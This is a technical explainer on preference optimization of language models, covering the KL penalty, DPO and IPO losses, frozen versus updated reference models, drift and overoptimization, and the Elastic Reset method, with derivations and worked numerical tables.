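# Resetting or updating the reference model during preference optimization

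## The reference model and the ways to move it

Preference training shifts a language model towards answers that people like better. It follows pretraining on a large body of text and, usually, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written examples of good answers. The model before preference training is the *starting model*. The model being trained is the *policy*, a reinforcement learning term for anything that assigns probabilities to actions (here, answers). Most methods also keep a second model in memory, the *reference model* or *anchor*, and penalize the policy for departing from it. Usually, the reference is a copy of the starting model, and its weights never change.

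Some methods do not keep the reference model frozen. They periodically copy the policy into it, or update it as a running average of the policy's weights. Other methods move the policy back to weights it had earlier. Whether any of these changes helps depends on what the frozen reference was for.

### What the penalty is for

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, a network that gives each answer a score. A reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), then trains the policy to score higher. The weak point is the reward model. It has learned from answers much like the starting model's, and far from those its scores are little better than guesses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give this as one reason for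 tying the policy to a reference. Their other reason is variety, since a policy without the tie can collapse onto single answers with high scores. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $D$, $y$ is an answer sampled from the policy, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of $y$ under the policy, which has weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is its probability under the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's answers, in nats (units of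 the natural logarithm). It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. At 3 nats, a typical answer from the policy is about twenty times as probable under the policy as under the reference.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this objective to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, with the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference. Human ratings were poor with $\beta$ at either 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

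The objective has an exact solution, and the solution shows how much of the reference survives in the trained model:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. The rest is the reference distribution with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. If the reference model assigns answer A a thousandth of the probability it assigns answer B, then A needs a reward advantage of $\beta\ln 1000\approx 6.9\beta$ to become as likely as B.

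### The DPO and IPO losses

Direct preference optimization (DPO) turns this formula around. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$, so any policy, together with a reference, implies a reward. Rafailov and colleagues put this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry model of human choice, under which an annotator prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The awkward $Z(x)$ cancels in the subtraction. Write $h$ for how much further the policy leans towards the preferred answer $y_w$, against the rejected answer $y_l$, than the reference does:

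$$h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log\sigma(\beta h)\big]$$

and a developer can minimize it on a fixed file of comparisons, with no separate reward model and no sampling. At the first step the policy equals the reference, so $h=0$ and every pair costs $\log 2$. From there the loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, without end.

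Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, object to exactly this. If the data show $y_w$ always beating $y_l$, the best DPO policy gives $y_l$ probability zero whatever $\beta$ is. Small samples make this common: a true preference of 80 percent will often look like 100 percent when only a few annotators have voted. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the endless slope with a target:

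$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

IPO trains the policy to favor the preferred answer over the rejected one by exactly $1/(2\beta)$ nats more than the reference does. (The IPO paper writes $\tau$ for DPO's $\beta$.) With $\beta=0.1$ the target is 5 nats, which multiplies the reference's odds by about 148. In the paper's simplest example, the reference gives two answers equal probability and one answer is always preferred. IPO then converges to a probability of 62 percent for the preferred answer when $\beta=1$ and 99.3 percent when $\beta=0.1$, while DPO converges to 100 percent in both cases.

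Neither loss contains the KL divergence itself. Both contain only the ratio between the probabilities of two answers, and *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that keeping this ratio near the reference's does not keep $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ near $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The probabilities of $y_w$ and $y_l$ can both fall a thousandfold with $h$ unchanged, and the lost probability then goes to answers that no annotator compared. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, cite earlier findings that both probabilities usually do fall during DPO training. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the KL constraint as implicit in the DPO loss. Because the constraint is only implicit, how far a DPO model has moved from the reference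 has to be measured after training.

### What can go wrong, and how the measures differ

*Drift* is the distance of the policy from the starting model, usually measured as a KL divergence averaged over a set of prompts. Drift equals the KL to the reference as long as the reference is a frozen copy of the starting model. Once the reference moves, the two differ, and mistaking one for the other causes a good deal of confusion.

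*Language degradation* is damage to the text, such as broken grammar, lost fluency, or repetition of the same few phrases. *Alignment tax* is the loss of abilities outside the training target. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) defines it as better preference scores that come with worse results on other language tasks. *Retention* is the share of abilities outside the training target that the trained model keeps, and measuring it requires testing those abilities.

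Ouyang and colleagues measured the alignment tax in InstructGPT. With worked examples in the prompt, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 had an F1 score of 69.75 on SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension test. The score fell to 65.90 after supervised fine-tuning and to 51.95 after PPO. On DROP, which also requires counting and arithmetic, the corresponding scores were 35.27, 35.85 and 27.78. When the researchers mixed pretraining text into the PPO updates, the scores rose to 69.93 on SQuAD v2 and 33.34 on DROP.

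*Overoptimization* concerns the training target itself. The reward goes on rising and true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human judges. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its verdicts, optimized policies against the small models, and watched the large one's score. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the true score under reinforcement learning followed

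$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve climbs, peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and comes down again. DPO and its relatives have no reward model to exploit, yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic fit in KL.

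A policy can drift far from the starting model in KL without losing any ability, and it can lose an ability with very little drift. Suppose preference training only changes how often a model opens with a stock phrase, from 1 percent of answers to 99 percent. The drift is $0.98\times\ln 99\approx 4.5$ nats per answer, and every ability is intact. Now suppose a second policy differs from the starting model only on requests for Welsh translation, which make up one prompt in a thousand, and its accuracy on them is 10 percent instead of 90. The divergence is $0.8\times\ln 9\approx 1.8$ nats on those prompts, but under 0.002 averaged over all prompts. The first policy has drifted more than two thousand times as far as the second by KL, but only the second has lost an ability. Gao and colleagues also make the general point that some changes raise KL without changing the reward, while small, well-targeted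 changes can alter behaviour substantially with little increase in KL.

Experiments with InstructGPT support this. Ouyang and colleagues tried to fix the alignment tax with the KL penalty alone, using a 1.3-billion-parameter model and pretrained GPT as the reference. Even when they raised $\beta$ to 2.0, a hundred times the default, performance on DROP and SQuAD did not fully recover, and the reward on held-out prompts dropped significantly.

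Still, KL is related to forgetting. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on post-training, reports that across runs by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, forgetting of earlier tasks closely followed the KL divergence from the original model ($R^2=0.96$), even though they measured the divergence on the new task's data. In setups like theirs, KL is an easily measured predictor of retention. But the Welsh example shows that an average can hide cases of forgetting, which only a retention test can find.

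### The complaint against a frozen reference

A frozen reference keeps the policy close to the starting model, which preserves that model's mistakes as well as its grammar and knowledge. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) works out a case for IPO. Let $\beta=0.1$, so that the target margin over the reference is 5 nats, and take a pair on which the reference favours the worse answer by 8 nats. A policy that reaches zero loss on this pair still ranks it wrongly, favouring the worse answer by 3 nats. If the developer then copies the policy into the reference and trains on the pair again, the target becomes 2 nats in favour of the better answer.

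The second half of the complaint is that the penalty grows as the policy improves. Gao and colleagues found that the reward model's score eventually rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, $K$. If the reward is $c\sqrt{K}$, where $c$ is a constant, and the penalty is $\beta K$, the objective peaks at $K=c^2/(4\beta^2)$, which is 25 nats for $c=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. Beyond that point, the penalty grows faster than the reward. The formula doesn't account for whether the answers are still improving at 25 nats, so optimization can stop too soon. Gorbatovski and colleagues write that "Moving away from the SFT policy is not inherently bad" (SFT is supervised fine-tuning), provided the results improve.

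The stopping point can also come too late, of course, and then a looser tie makes matters worse. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much divergence a given set of preference data can support. In their idealized model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the data hold $M$ comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The gain over the base policy is then at most

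$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The useful budget grows only with the logarithm of the data, so doubling the comparisons adds about 0.7 nats. The second term in the bracket applies to any policy that learns from those $M$ comparisons alone, so moving the reference cannot raise it. A moving reference can help a policy reach that ceiling if the frozen one stopped it short, but going higher requires new information.

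The explicit penalty also did little against overoptimization in experiments by Gao and colleagues. Like early stopping, it made the policy halt sooner on the curve of true score against KL but did not improve the curve. They caution that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

Developers can also loosen the policy's tie to the reference model by changing the KL penalty. According to Lambert, the first RLHF work on language models set a target KL and used a controller to adjust $\beta$ to hit it. Several 2026 recipes, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, drop the penalty altogether. Lambert attributes the penalty's smaller role to rewards that a program can verify, which are much harder to overoptimize than a reward model's scores. In a recipe for terminal agents that he worked on, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the team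 settled on $\beta=0$. Moving the reference is an intermediate option between penalizing distance from a fixed reference and removing the penalty.

### Pulling back and moving forward

Let $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\theta_0$ be the weights of the policy, the reference model and the starting model. A method can intervene on either $\theta$ or $\phi$, with nearly opposite effects.

*Pulling back* replaces $\theta$ with earlier weights, or with an average that includes them. This immediately changes the policy's answers. It should reduce drift, but it usually loses some of the reward too. The method helps if further training recovers the reward faster than it rebuilds the drift. Elastic Reset is an example.

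*Moving forward* replaces $\phi$ with the policy's weights or brings it closer to them. The update itself doesn't change the policy's answers or its drift from the starting model. It lowers the KL to the reference, which weakens the pull on later training steps, so repeated updates loosen the limit on total drift. Trust-region DPO and ProRL move the reference forward, and WARP combines an averaged reference with a return towards the start. After each full copy, the KL to the current reference drops to zero even though the policy is as far from the starting model as before, so the developer has to keep $\theta_0$ and measure drift against it.

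PPO already has a moving reference point because, as Gao and colleagues note, its update rule implicitly penalizes distance from a recent version of the policy. This limits how fast the policy changes, but only indirectly limits how far it drifts. In their runs, the implicit penalty seemed to produce less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, and they did not know why.

Forward moves come in two forms. A *hard update* copies the policy into the reference every $m$ steps: $\phi\leftarrow\theta$. A *soft update* mixes in a fraction $w$ of the policy:

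$$\phi\leftarrow w\,\theta+(1-w)\,\phi$$

The reference stays frozen when $w=0$, and the soft update becomes a hard one when $w=1$. Averaging the weights of two neural networks does not generally produce a sensible network, but Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that it is justified here because both models started from the same parameters. Some papers instead report the coefficient on the old reference, $1-w$, so 0.99 in one paper can mean the same as 0.01 in another.

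Repeated soft updates make the reference an *exponential moving average* (EMA) of the policy. Let $\theta_n$ be the policy's weights at the $n$-th update. Unrolling the rule gives

$$\phi_n=w\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}(1-w)^k\,\theta_{n-k}+(1-w)^n\,\theta_0$$

The newest policy weights have a coefficient of $w$, those from one update earlier have $w(1-w)$, and so on. After $n$ updates, the starting model's coefficient is $(1-w)^n$. At $w=0.1$, it falls below 1 percent after 44 updates, and from then on the reference retains almost nothing of the starting model except what the policy has retained.

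The *lag* is the average age of the weights in this mixture. Once the starting model's share is negligible, the age in updates is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}k\,w(1-w)^k=w\cdot\frac{1-w}{w^2}=\frac{1-w}{w}$$

and since updates come every $m$ steps, the lag in training steps is

$$\text{lag}=\frac{m\,(1-w)}{w}$$

For $w=0.1$ and an update at every step ($m=1$), this gives a lag of $0.9/0.1=9$ steps. If the policy's weights moved in a straight line at constant speed, the reference would equal the policy from nine steps earlier. With $w=0.01$ the lag is 99 steps. With $w=0.6$ it is two thirds of a step, so the reference is nearly identical to the policy.

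The formula gives the lag just after an update. The reference stays fixed between updates, so the lag grows by one with each training step, which adds $(m-1)/2$ steps on average. This correction is zero for soft updates at every step. With hard updates, it is the entire lag. If the developer replaces the reference every 512 steps, its age ranges from 0 to 511 steps and averages about 256.

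## How repeated updates loosen the limit on drift

A hard update leaves the policy's answers unchanged, but it changes the policy that further training produces. The effect is easiest to calculate in an idealized case where training solves the penalized objective exactly, the developer copies the solution into the reference, and training restarts with the same rewards and $\beta$.

### One round, solved exactly

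For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over answers:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

Let $\pi^*(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, the exact solution stated earlier. Since $r(y)=\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, both terms in the bracket fit under one logarithm, and the sum becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

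The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum.

By the same identity, a policy that stops short of $\pi^*$ in a given round falls below the maximum of the objective by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) use this expression for the loss from any mismatch with the optimum in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*. They also point out that an answer with probability zero under the reference has probability zero under $\pi^*$, whatever its reward. Its probability therefore stays at zero through any number of updates.

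### Many rounds

Now let each solution become the next reference. The second round multiplies by $\exp(r/\beta)$ again, the third does so once more, and after $k$ rounds

$$\pi_k(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{k\,r(y)}{\beta}\Big)=\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y)}{\beta/k}\Big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. This is the solution of a single round against the frozen starting model with the coefficient $\beta/k$. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive this equivalence. Ten complete rounds at $\beta=0.1$ end where one round at $\beta=0.01$ would have ended.

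As the number of updates $k$ grows, probability concentrates on the highest-reward answers, and the KL penalty has no effect on the policy that training approaches. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) therefore treats the choice of reference as a setting. Its algorithm optimizes the KL-regularized objective if the reference stays fixed, and the reward alone if the reference is updated every round.

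Take three answers, A, B and C, with starting probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, rewards 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta=1$.

| After round | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Mean reward | KL to current reference | KL to starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 1.62 | 0.27 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 1.88 | 0.10 | 1.83 |

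A training log would normally record the KL to the current reference at the end of each round, before the next copy. This value falls from 0.34 to 0.10 nats while drift grows more than fivefold. Even the sum of the logged values, 0.71 nats, is well below the drift of 1.83 nats. When rounds are short, the logged value is roughly the variance of the reward among the policy's answers, divided by $2\beta^2$. It therefore mostly reflects how much reward the policy can still gain by shifting between answers, and it goes to zero once the policy has settled on one answer, however far it has drifted.

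Drift in this example can't exceed $\ln 10\approx 2.3$ nats, because C started at a probability of one in ten. The ceiling is low only because the example is so small. A specific paragraph can easily have a starting probability of $e^{-100}$, and a policy that always produces it has drifted 100 nats.

There is a way to move the reference and still keep a limit. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) penalizes the KL to the starting model and the KL to the latest policy together, and *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) uses a target of the same shape. With a fixed reward, that target is

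$$\pi_{t+1}\;\propto\;\pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}\,\exp(r/\beta)$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the starting model's share. The accumulated multiple of $r/\beta$ is now $1+(1-\alpha)+(1-\alpha)^2+\dots$, which never exceeds $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.5$ it stops at 2, so in the example C's probability levels off at 0.71 and drift at 1.21 nats, no matter how many rounds follow.

### The same argument for IPO, and why DPO differs

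IPO trains the policy toward a finite margin of $1/(2\beta)$ over the reference. If training converges and the developer then copies the policy into the reference, the next round adds another $1/(2\beta)$ on the same pair. After $k$ converged rounds, the policy favours the preferred answer by $k/(2\beta)$ nats more than the starting model did.

Repeated updates on the same pairs gradually remove the limit on drift that IPO's finite target was meant to provide. In the earlier example of two equally likely answers, one of which always wins, ten rounds at $\beta=1$ give the winner the same 99.3 percent as one round at $\beta=0.1$. The IPO loss starts every round at $1/(4\beta^2)$ and ends it at zero, so the training logs of the first and tenth rounds can look the same.

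The argument holds only if each round uses the same pairs. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) restates the general form of IPO, in which an answer's probability of beating a rival drawn from a fixed sampling policy takes the place of the reward. If the rivals come from the improving policy instead, these probabilities change from round to round and the rounds no longer add up to a simple multiple. For this reason, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) separates the effects of the sampling strategy and the reference, giving an explicit formula for the IPO solution in terms of both.

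This argument fails for DPO on a pair that annotators always label the same way, because the loss has no finite optimum there even with a frozen reference. Training never converges to a policy that could be copied into the reference, so there is no finite limit on drift for updates to multiply. In practice, the number of training steps, the learning rate and the other examples in the data limit the margin. An update resets $h$ to zero and restores the gradient, which had shrunk as the loss flattened. The trust-region DPO paper defends this with an argument about the curvature of the loss.

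DPO has a finite optimum when annotators disagree about which of two answers is better. If a share $p$ of them prefers one answer, the loss is lowest at $h=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $h$ is the change from the reference in the log-odds of that answer over the other. If the reference is reset to the current policy after each round, the total change after $k$ converged rounds is $k$ times as large.

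Experiments that lower $\beta$ directly show roughly how far the limit on drift can be loosened before a DPO model gets worse. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models against frozen references and scored them on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own. The model based on Mistral 7B scored 14.03 at $\beta=0.1$, peaked at 16.25 at $\beta=0.01$, and fell to 12.36 at 0.005. The Tulu 2 model peaked at a higher $\beta$, scoring 10.46 at 0.02 and 7.86 at 0.01, and produced degenerate text at 0.005. If the equivalence held exactly, ten rounds at $\beta=0.1$ would match training at $\beta=0.01$, which is about right for the Mistral model but too low for the Tulu 2 model.

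### What the algebra leaves out

Real rounds rarely finish. A policy that covers only part of the way to each round's optimum usually drifts less than the formula predicts, so the count of updates overstates the loosening. The errors also carry over, since each unfinished policy is the next reference. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that approximate rounds still converge at the exact method's rate, apart from a constant, if every one of $T$ rounds ends within

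$$\frac{1}{64\,C\,T^2\ln(eT)}$$

nats of its exact solution. Here $C$ is one divided by the starting model's probability of giving a best answer, averaged over prompts. In the three-answer example, $C=10$ and $T=3$, and the tolerance is about 0.00008 nats, against moves of 0.10 to 0.34 nats per round. The condition is sufficient and may be far from necessary, but Huang and colleagues note that developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps per inner loop, which is a long way from solving anything.

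The formula applies whether or not the reward is correct. Suppose the reward model is wrong about C, and C is really worth 0. The mean true reward is then the probability of B, which starts at 0.20 and is 0.27, 0.19 and 0.09 after the three rounds. The reward model's score rises throughout and the logged KL falls, so the training log shows no sign that the policy ends up worse than it started.

Finite data cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose two equally good answers are equally likely under the starting model, and 11 of 20 annotators happen to choose the first. One IPO round at $\beta=0.1$ gives the first answer a margin of 0.5 nats, or a probability of 62 percent. Ten rounds on the same 20 votes increase the margin to 5 nats, or 99.3 percent. Collecting new votes in each round would tend to cancel the error, because the next 20 annotators could as easily favor the second answer.

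For predicting how well a model retains its abilities, the algebra's most serious omission is that prompts share weights. The algebra gives each prompt its own probabilities, so when all answers to a prompt have the same reward, the exact solution leaves the policy on that prompt unchanged. Every ability outside the training target would therefore survive. In a neural network, an update on one prompt also changes the answers to others, and the formula cannot predict the resulting loss of abilities, known as the alignment tax.

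### The case for small steps

The argument for running $k$ rounds instead of lowering $\beta$ is that training against a nearby reference may be easier than training against a distant one, and a policy that moves the same distance in small steps may end up better.

This works like *mirror descent*, an optimization method in which each step improves a linear approximation of the objective while penalizing distance from the current point. KL divergence is a natural measure of distance between probability distributions. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) equates one step of KL-penalized PPO with a mirror descent step that uses this distance. Expected reward is already linear in the answer probabilities, so in the idealized case a complete round followed by a hard update is exactly one such step. Shu and colleagues reach the same conclusion for supervised training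 on reward-weighted samples, and treat unfinished rounds as deviations from the exact step.

Trust-region policy optimization (TRPO), the 2015 forerunner of PPO, caps the KL divergence of each update, whereas mirror descent penalizes it. Neither method bounds the total drift over many updates. For small moves, KL grows with the square of the distance, so ten steps of 0.01 nats in the same direction produce a total divergence of about 1 nat, not 0.1.

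Huang and colleagues give the strongest theoretical reason to prefer the slower route. They study REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method underlying PPO, and construct a case where the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six. With a frozen reference or none, the probability of that answer first collapses, even though the average reward keeps rising. This happens because a policy-gradient step raises each answer's score in proportion to its current probability, so a common, fairly good answer can gain probability faster than a rarer, better one. Learning stalls once the best answer is so rare that the policy almost never samples it. REINFORCE needs a number of steps exponential in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ to get within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum reward.

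A strong penalty would prevent the collapse, but with a frozen reference it would also keep the policy from getting near the maximum. Hard updates can prevent the collapse and still let the policy get near the maximum, because each round can use a large $\beta$ and, if solved exactly, multiplies the best answer's probability by a larger factor than any other answer's. For a simplified PPO with hard updates, the number of steps in the same construction grows only as $1/\varepsilon^3$, ignoring logarithmic factors. These end-to-end guarantees cover a model with frozen features and a single trainable layer of weights. They also assume that the reward is correct, and faster progress towards a flawed reward is not an advantage.

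Drawing fresh samples each round is a separate benefit. Shu and colleagues show that if the reference solves a problem with probability $p$, a one-time dataset needs on the order of $1/p$ samples per prompt before training can put high probability on correct answers, and extra epochs on the same data cannot make up for too few samples. A policy that has improved from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in 100 needs a tenth as many samples in its next round. But ordinary RLHF already samples from the current policy while keeping the reference frozen, so this argument supports drawing new samples more than updating the reference.

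Ackermann and colleagues separated the two by sampling from the current policy in both arms. They trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model fitted to labels from a larger "gold" reward model. One arm had a frozen reference and $\beta=0.06$. The other had $\beta=0.3$ and a hard update every 200 steps, so five complete rounds should match the first arm. The scores from the training reward model roughly matched, but the gold scores were clearly higher with hard updates. Keeping the starting model as reference and lowering $\beta$ to $\beta/i$ in round $i$ has the same exact solutions as hard updates, but it closed only part of the gap.

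The proposed explanation is that late in each round, after the reward has levelled off, the policy moves to flatter regions where the reward model is more accurate, and the updated reference then keeps it near them. With $\beta$ tuned separately for each method, the 1-billion-parameter model beat the dataset's reference summaries 78.1 percent of the time with hard updates and 62.2 percent without. Hard updates did not help in every setting. On summarization with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the win rate was 82.0 percent with them and 82.5 percent without. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, hard updates were about even with the frozen reference at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and did worse at 3 billion, with 49.2 percent against 52.8 percent. All of these win rates measure performance on the training target, so they don't show whether hard updates harm other abilities.

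## Elastic Reset: pulling the policy back to an average of itself

At regular intervals, Elastic Reset moves the policy part of the way back to the starting model and leaves any reference model unchanged, whereas a hard update sets the reference to the current policy. Michael Noukhovitch and co-authors introduced the method at NeurIPS 2023 in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*. Noukhovitch also co-authored the hard-update experiments by Ackermann and colleagues.

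The usual KL penalty guards against the alignment tax, which the paper also calls language drift, by changing the objective. Every gradient step then trades off reward against closeness to the initial model. Elastic Reset keeps the objective unchanged, trains the policy as usual for a while, and then undoes part of the policy's change.

### The algorithm

Elastic Reset runs on top of an ordinary reinforcement learning method. Next to the policy's weights $\theta$, the developer keeps an exponential moving average of them, $\bar\theta$. Both begin as copies of the starting model $\theta_0$. Training then repeats four steps:

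1. Update the policy once with the usual objective.
2. Update the average, $\bar\theta\leftarrow d\,\bar\theta+(1-d)\,\theta$. The decay $d$ lies between 0 and 1 and equals $1-w$ in the notation of the soft update.
3. After every $n$ training steps, copy the average into the policy, $\theta\leftarrow\bar\theta$.
4. Straight after that copy, return the average to the starting model, $\bar\theta\leftarrow\theta_0$.

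The order of the last two steps matters because swapping them would reset the policy to its starting weights and erase everything it had learned.

The average $\bar\theta$ has the same form as a softly updated reference, but it serves only as a point to restart from. The loss does not include the policy's distance from $\bar\theta$, so $\bar\theta$ does not affect the gradient. The abstract accordingly describes the method as working "without explicitly modifying the training objective". The algorithm is compatible with a KL penalty but does not need one.

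If there is a KL penalty, its reference remains the frozen starting model. A reset should then lower the KL to the reference because the policy has moved closer to the start. A hard update also lowers the logged KL but leaves the drift unchanged, so either kind of reset can produce a similar sawtooth pattern in a training log.

Elastic Reset adds little overhead. It needs memory for one more set of weights, plus a stored copy of the starting model, and the averaging takes almost no computation compared with a training step.

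### One weight, ten steps at a time

In an invented example of how the resets limit drift, a single weight starts at 0 and training raises it by 1 at every step. The decay is 0.9, and a reset happens every 10 steps.

| Reset | Weight before the reset | Weight after the reset | Weight without any resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 4.1 | 10 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 6.8 | 20 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 8.6 | 30 |
| 4 | 18.6 | 9.7 | 40 |
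| Limit | 21.9 | 11.9 | none |

After ten steps, the starting model still makes up $0.9^{10}\approx 35$ percent of the average, and the policy's weights since the last reset make up the other 65 percent. Each reset therefore removes about a third of the distance the policy had covered when the cycle began, plus a fixed amount because the latest ten steps are averaged. The pull gets stronger as the policy moves further away, as with a stretched elastic band. At the limit, each reset removes exactly the 10 units that the next ten steps add.

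In general, if $s_k$ is the restart point after the $k$-th reset, then

$$s_{k+1}=(1-d^{\,n})\,s_k+g,\qquad g=n-\frac{d\,(1-d^{\,n})}{1-d}$$

and the restart points approach $g/d^{\,n}$. With $d=0.9$ and $n=10$, $g$ is 4.14 and the limit is 11.9.

The bound depends on the fourth step of the algorithm, which returns the average to the start. If the developer copies the average into the policy but skips this step, both sets of weights begin the next cycle at 4.1. Every cycle then adds the same amount, so drift reaches 4.1, 8.3, 12.4, 16.6, and so on. It grows at 41 percent of its normal speed, but without limit. Repeated hard updates of the reference have the same effect.

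Removing the average and resetting the policy directly to the starting model has the opposite fault, because no progress carries over from one cycle to the next. The weight climbs from 0 to 10 in every cycle, so running more cycles achieves no more than training for ten steps and stopping.

The interval between resets strongly affects the ceiling that the restart points approach. With resets every 5 steps, the ceiling is 2.2. With resets every 20 steps, it is 99.5, because the starting model's share of the average has fallen to 12 percent by the time of the reset. Doubling the interval from 10 to 20 steps raises the ceiling more than eightfold. It also slows the approach, so the restart points take 360 steps instead of 60 to cover nine tenths of the way to the ceiling.

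### Reward against drift

Noukhovitch and colleagues argue that the commonly used test metrics are insufficient for comparing methods, so they instead compare how each method trades reward against drift. A natural graph of this trade-off has drift on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis. Each training run starts at the left edge, where drift is zero, and traces a curve. A method is better than another if its curve is higher, meaning it earns more reward at the same drift. Final reward alone is a poor basis for comparison, since almost any method can raise it by training longer and drifting further.

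The graph also distinguishes methods that offer a better trade-off from those that only keep drift small. Stopping early only keeps drift small, as did the KL penalty in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

We can test which claim the resets can support by adding a second weight to the toy policy. The first weight still rises by 1 per step and is useless for the task, so it represents drift. The second is useful and has a best value of 10, and each training step closes a fifth of the remaining gap. The table compares Elastic Reset, with the same decay and interval as before, to three other runs. The KL penalty pulls both weights back toward their starting values in proportion to their distance from them, which is how a KL penalty acts for small moves. Its strength is set to give the same final drift as Elastic Reset.

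| Run | Useful weight (best is 10) | Drift weight |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, 100 steps | 10.0 | 100 |
| No penalty, stopped after 22 steps | 9.9 | 22 |
| KL penalty, long run | 8.1 | 21.9 |
| Elastic Reset, long run, just before a reset | 9.5 | 21.9 |
| Elastic Reset, long run, just after a reset | 5.7 | 11.9 |

Elastic Reset does better than the penalty here. The penalty pulls on the useful weight at every step and keeps it short of its best value, whereas after a reset the useful weight has ten steps to recover without a penalty. It recovers most of the loss because it learns fast when it is far from its target, which the drift weight does not. If the drift weight learned fast and the useful weight slowly, the resets would mostly destroy progress.

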